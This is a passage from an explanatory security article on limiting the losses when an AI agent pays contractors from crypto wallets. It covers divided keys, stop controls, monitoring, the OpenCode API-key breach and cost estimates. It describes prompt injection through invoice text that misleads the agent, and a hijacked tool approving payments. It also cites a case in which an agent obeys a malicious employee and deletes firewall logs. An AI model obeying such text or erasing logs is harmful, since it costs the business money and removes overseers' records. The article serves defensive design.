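| Approval key | The owner | The office computer | Open supplier accounts and issue API keys, without access to either wallet | $500 of prepaid credit, with no automatic top-up | The owner or partner, at each supplier |
| Supplier API keys | A proxy program | The signing program's server | Use one supplier's service each | A share of the $500 | The owner or partner, at that supplier |
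| Four stop keys | The three signers and a monitoring program | Phones, and a separate monitoring service | Halt the payout wallet, but not send money or restart it | None needed | Any two signers |

The agent holds none of these credentials, only a login for submitting requests. The signing program pays a contractor's bill only if it matches the contract. Any other bill needs two signers, who can pay it from the reserve. Gong recommends a similar split, where fixed rules settle questions such as whether a recipient is on the list, and people make the judgement calls.

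The proxy adds an API key to each request the agent sends to a supplier, so the agent never sees the key. In the interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), Vinay Thakker of KloudStax warns that a proxy can become a confused deputy if it attaches credentials to any request the agent makes. He adds that a vault on the agent's own machine only moves the secret. The example business therefore runs the proxy on the other server and lets it contact only approved suppliers.

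Many tools store secrets much less carefully. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes tools that connect AI models to other services and keep long-term API keys in plain text, often in files that any user of the computer can read. Trend Micro (2026) reports that in an April 2026 breach at the hosting company Vercel, customers' secrets were readable from inside the company's systems unless they had been marked as sensitive.

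The business does not have to write all this software. *Governance by Design* (2026) lists agent wallets that already offer spending limits, recipient allowlists and time delays. One of them, Clawlett, uses Safe and Zodiac Roles, the combination involved in the $6.45 million loss of November 2026. A business that buys a ready-made wallet therefore still has to test that it blocks bad payments.

### Four failures

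The largest losses occur if the attacker has an accomplice on the contractor list and nobody notices until the money runs out.

| Failure | Largest loss with one key | Largest loss with the divided design |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the payout key | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Text in an invoice misleads the agent | $200,000 | $5,500 |
| An intruder takes over the servers | $200,000 | $5,500 |
| One signer is dishonest | $200,000 | $0 |

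A thief with the payout key would need an accomplice on the allowlist to gain anything. Even then, the daily cap would keep the thief from taking the full $5,000 until the third day.

An attacker might mislead the agent into requesting a $200,000 payment to a stranger, but the signing program would reject the request. The attacker could still set up as a data seller and collect $100 a day, or get the agent to waste the $500 of supplier credit. To take the full $5,500, the attacker would need false bills that matched an accomplice's contract.

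An intruder on the signing program's server can skip the contract check by using the payout key directly, though the wallet's own limits still apply. If one hosting company runs both of the business's servers and suffers a breach like Railway's, an intruder may get the payout key, the lookup key and the supplier keys, which together give access to $5,000 in the wallet and $500 in credit.

A dishonest signer acting alone can't send money from either wallet, but can halt payouts and cancel large transfers. The $0 in the table applies only if the second signer checks what they sign and the dishonest signer doesn't administer the servers. A signer who does could copy the payout key, and the largest loss would then be $5,500.

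Every refill puts another $5,000 at risk. Before sending the money, the signers should compare the past week's payments with the contracts, then issue new payout and lookup keys. Any old key a thief has copied will then stop working before the money arrives. But an intruder who is still on the server can copy the new keys too.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from four other countries, describes a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and approves payments through it. This triggers no alert because the payments are logged as a trusted agent's normal work. The guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks. Paying contractors from a wallet that holds $200,000 hardly counts as low-risk, but paying them from the $5,000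 wallet comes much closer.

### What the design does not stop

A fraudulent contractor who is already on the list can still send the false $100 bills described earlier. At one bill a day, the business would lose $36,500 a year. The loss can reach more than seven times the payout wallet's balance because the signers keep refilling the wallet.

Random checks limit this kind of fraud. Suppose the partner checks one payment in ten, chosen at random, and always recognises a false bill. The fraud would last ten bills and cost $1,000 on average. There is about a 10% chance that it would go undetected for 22 bills and cost at least $2,200. The partner has to check the work itself, since a false bill can match the contract.

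An attacker who robs or deceives two signers at once could also steal from the reserve. The different makes of signing device and the 48-hour delay make such a theft less likely to succeed, but it could still cost $195,000.

### The OpenCode breach

Recovering from a key theft starts with revoking the key in the right place. OpenCode, which makes a programming agent, runs an optional service called Console, where a team can save its API key for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Console adds the key to team members' requests so that they never see it, much like the proxy in the example business.

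On the night of October 16, 2026, an intruder reached an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. OpenCode emailed the affected 1.4% of Console users the next morning. In a public statement quoted in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026), OpenCode called the incident "related to a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model.

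The Hacker News explains that deleting a key from Console does not revoke it, so the AI provider still accepts any copy a thief has made. A budget set in Console doesn't limit the thief either, because it covers only requests that pass through Console. The owner has to revoke the key in the provider's dashboard and set any spending limit there.

When OpenCode issues a key for its own services, however, GitGuardian's *OpenCode API Key* tells the owner to delete it in the OpenCode dashboard. In both cases, the owner has to revoke the key at the company that accepts it, which may not be the company that stored it.

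One user reported unauthorized charges of $281 at OpenAI and $168 at Anthropic, and another reported losing $1,700. These figures come from the users themselves, and OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied or used a key. According to 新智元's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026), some users' balances fell to zero and triggered automatic top-ups, and Anthropic revoked all the Claude keys it suspected had leaked. Anthropic could revoke the keys without waiting for their owners because it runs the system that accepts them.

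If the example business had saved a supplier key in Console, it could have lost at most its $500 of credit. But with automatic top-ups, the loss would have continued until somebody noticed. With a separate key for each tool, the business could also have seen which tool the leak came from.

Other companies face the same problem when they give their keys to a supplier. In *Notion Breach Fallout*, Gonzales (2026) reports that Notion, which makes software for organising work, disclosed in November that third-party API keys had been exposed after a breach at the AI company Fireworks AI.

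### Stopping payments and replacing keys

The business can hand out the stop keys freely because they can halt payments but not send them. A thief who stole one could delay the contractors' pay but not take any money. Any one signer can halt payouts from a phone, and two signers must agree to restart them.

A stop control has to work against a copied key as well as against the agent. *AESP* (2026) proposes a payment system in which the owner can freeze an agent so that the signing software stops signing for it. This works as long as the key never leaves that software, but a thief with a copy could sign on another computer despite the freeze. The example business avoids this by putting the stop in the payout wallet's program, where it blocks every copy of the key.

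#### Alerts

The monitoring program reads payments from the blockchain and sends alerts to the signers' phones. It can also halt the wallet, for example if more than $1,500 leaves in a day. It should not be hosted by the same company as the servers, and the agent should not be able to change the program's settings or delete its records.

In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

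Suppliers' own alerts are useful for the same reason. *OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026) reports that some OpenCode users said they had received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenCode told them about the breach.

#### How long should a key last?

The Australian guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. The contractors' payments take a few minutes each evening, so the payout key could expire after an hour instead of a week, and a copy stolen the next morning would be useless.

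But somebody would have to issue a new key every day. If a program on the server did it automatically, an intruder could use that program to get fresh keys. For the same reason, Thakker calls a refresh token, which software uses to obtain new short-lived credentials, a long-lived secret "by another name" when it is stored beside the agent. A weekly key that two people issue by hand is a reasonable compromise for a small business.

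#### In what order?

OpenCode advised revoking the exposed key and then creating a new one. The security company Safeguard, as summarized by Poireault, recommends creating the replacement first. Revoking first stops the thief sooner but interrupts the business's work. For the payout key, the business should halt the wallet immediately, because paying contractors a day late costs much less than a theft. For a supplier key with $50 of credit left, creating the replacement first is probably fine.

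Safeguard also recommends testing the old key to confirm that the provider rejects it. The test is worth repeating after half an hour, since some deleted Google keys kept working for up to 23 minutes.

After a break-in, the business needs to rebuild the server before putting new keys on it. Railway reopened its builds while the attacker still had a way in. The signers should also look for thefts that may have happened before the first suspicious payment.

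The business could rehearse all of this twice a year by halting the wallet, replacing the keys and checking that the old ones fail. Each pair of signers could also send $1 from the reserve, which would reveal a lost device or forgotten password while the other two signers can still replace that key.

### What do the controls cost?

Suppose an hour of anyone's time costs $60. The hours below are also assumptions, and a business can substitute its own.

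| Cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 45 hours and $300 of signing devices, spread over three years | $1,000 |
| Refills and new keys | Two people for 15 minutes a week | $1,560 |
| Checking bills | Two hours a month | $1,440 |
| Rehearsals | Three people for two hours, twice a year | $720 |
| Missed refills | 1.5 a year, at $200 each | $300 |
| Total | | $5,020 |

A refill fails when two or more of the three signers are away. If each is away on 10% of Mondays, independently of the others, 2.8% of refills fail, or about 1.5 a year. If the business had only two signers and needed both, it would miss almost ten a year. The 1.5 figure is probably too low for a firm whose staff all take the same holidays.

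The 48-hour delay also requires planning. To pay a $20,000 tax bill from the reserve on Friday, two people have to sign by Wednesday.

The business also has more secrets to protect. Even with one supplier, it has 11 credentials instead of one, plus backups of the reserve keys. But none of the 11 alone gives a thief access to more than $5,000.

#### When do the controls pay for themselves?

A cheaper arrangement gives each power its own key but leaves the reserve under one custody key on the owner's computer. Suppose setup takes 10 hours and refills take the owner 10 minutes a week, for a total of $720 a year.

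| Arrangement for $200,000 | Expected yearly loss | Cost of controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key on three machines | $19,400 | $0 | $19,400 |
| A separate key for each power | $10,000 | $720 | $10,720 |
| The full design | $730 | $5,020 | $5,750 |

The loss estimates are based on the leak chances given earlier. The $10,000 is the earlier $6,100 plus the expected loss from a 2% chance that the owner loses the only custody key. The $730 includes expected losses from theft from the reserve and the payout wallet, and from the chance that two signers lose their keys. This estimate assumes that the signers cancel nine out of ten fraudulent transfers during the 48-hour delay.

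The cheapest arrangement depends on the total balance, *B*. With separate keys, the yearly cost is 5% of *B* plus $720. With the full design, it is 0.244% of (*B* − $5,000), plus $250 for the payout wallet and $5,020 for the controls. The full design is therefore cheaper than separate keys when *B* is above about $95,000. Separate keys are cheaper than one shared key when *B* is above about $15,000.

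The $95,000 figure rises to about $177,000 if the hourly rate is $120. It rises to about $124,000 if nobody watches for suspicious transfers, because the delay is then useless. In either case, the full design would still be worthwhile for a business with $200,000.

The comparison includes the cost of checking bills but not the fraud that the checks prevent. It also leaves out the risk of a misled agent, which was $4,000 a year in the earlier example. Including that risk would strengthen the case against using one key.

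### When is one key enough?

One key is defensible when the balance is small, nothing refills it automatically, the owner could bear to lose all of it, and the key doesn't open any other account. Avalanche's demonstration agent, with $0.75 in its wallet, easily meets these conditions. Using the example's figures, a one-key wallet with $5,000 has an expected loss of about $485 a year, less than the $720 it would cost to manage separate keys.

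If a wallet refills automatically, a thief can empty it repeatedly. The same applies to prepaid services. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) reports that thieves who took over Claude accounts could cause additional charges if the owner had turned on automatic reloads.

A one-person business has no second signer, but it can still use several keys. The owner could keep one signing device at the office, one at home and one in a bank's safe-deposit box, and require two of them for each transfer. This protects against the theft or loss of one device. It gives less protection against a convincing fraud, because the same person reads the request both times.

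The amount of money a single key controls can also grow as a business saves. A business that starts with $2,000 and saves $1,000 a week has $15,000 after 13 weeks. It can limit the amount at risk by having its software send anything above $5,000 to a reserve address every night. Sending money there doesn't require the reserve's keys, so they can stay offline.
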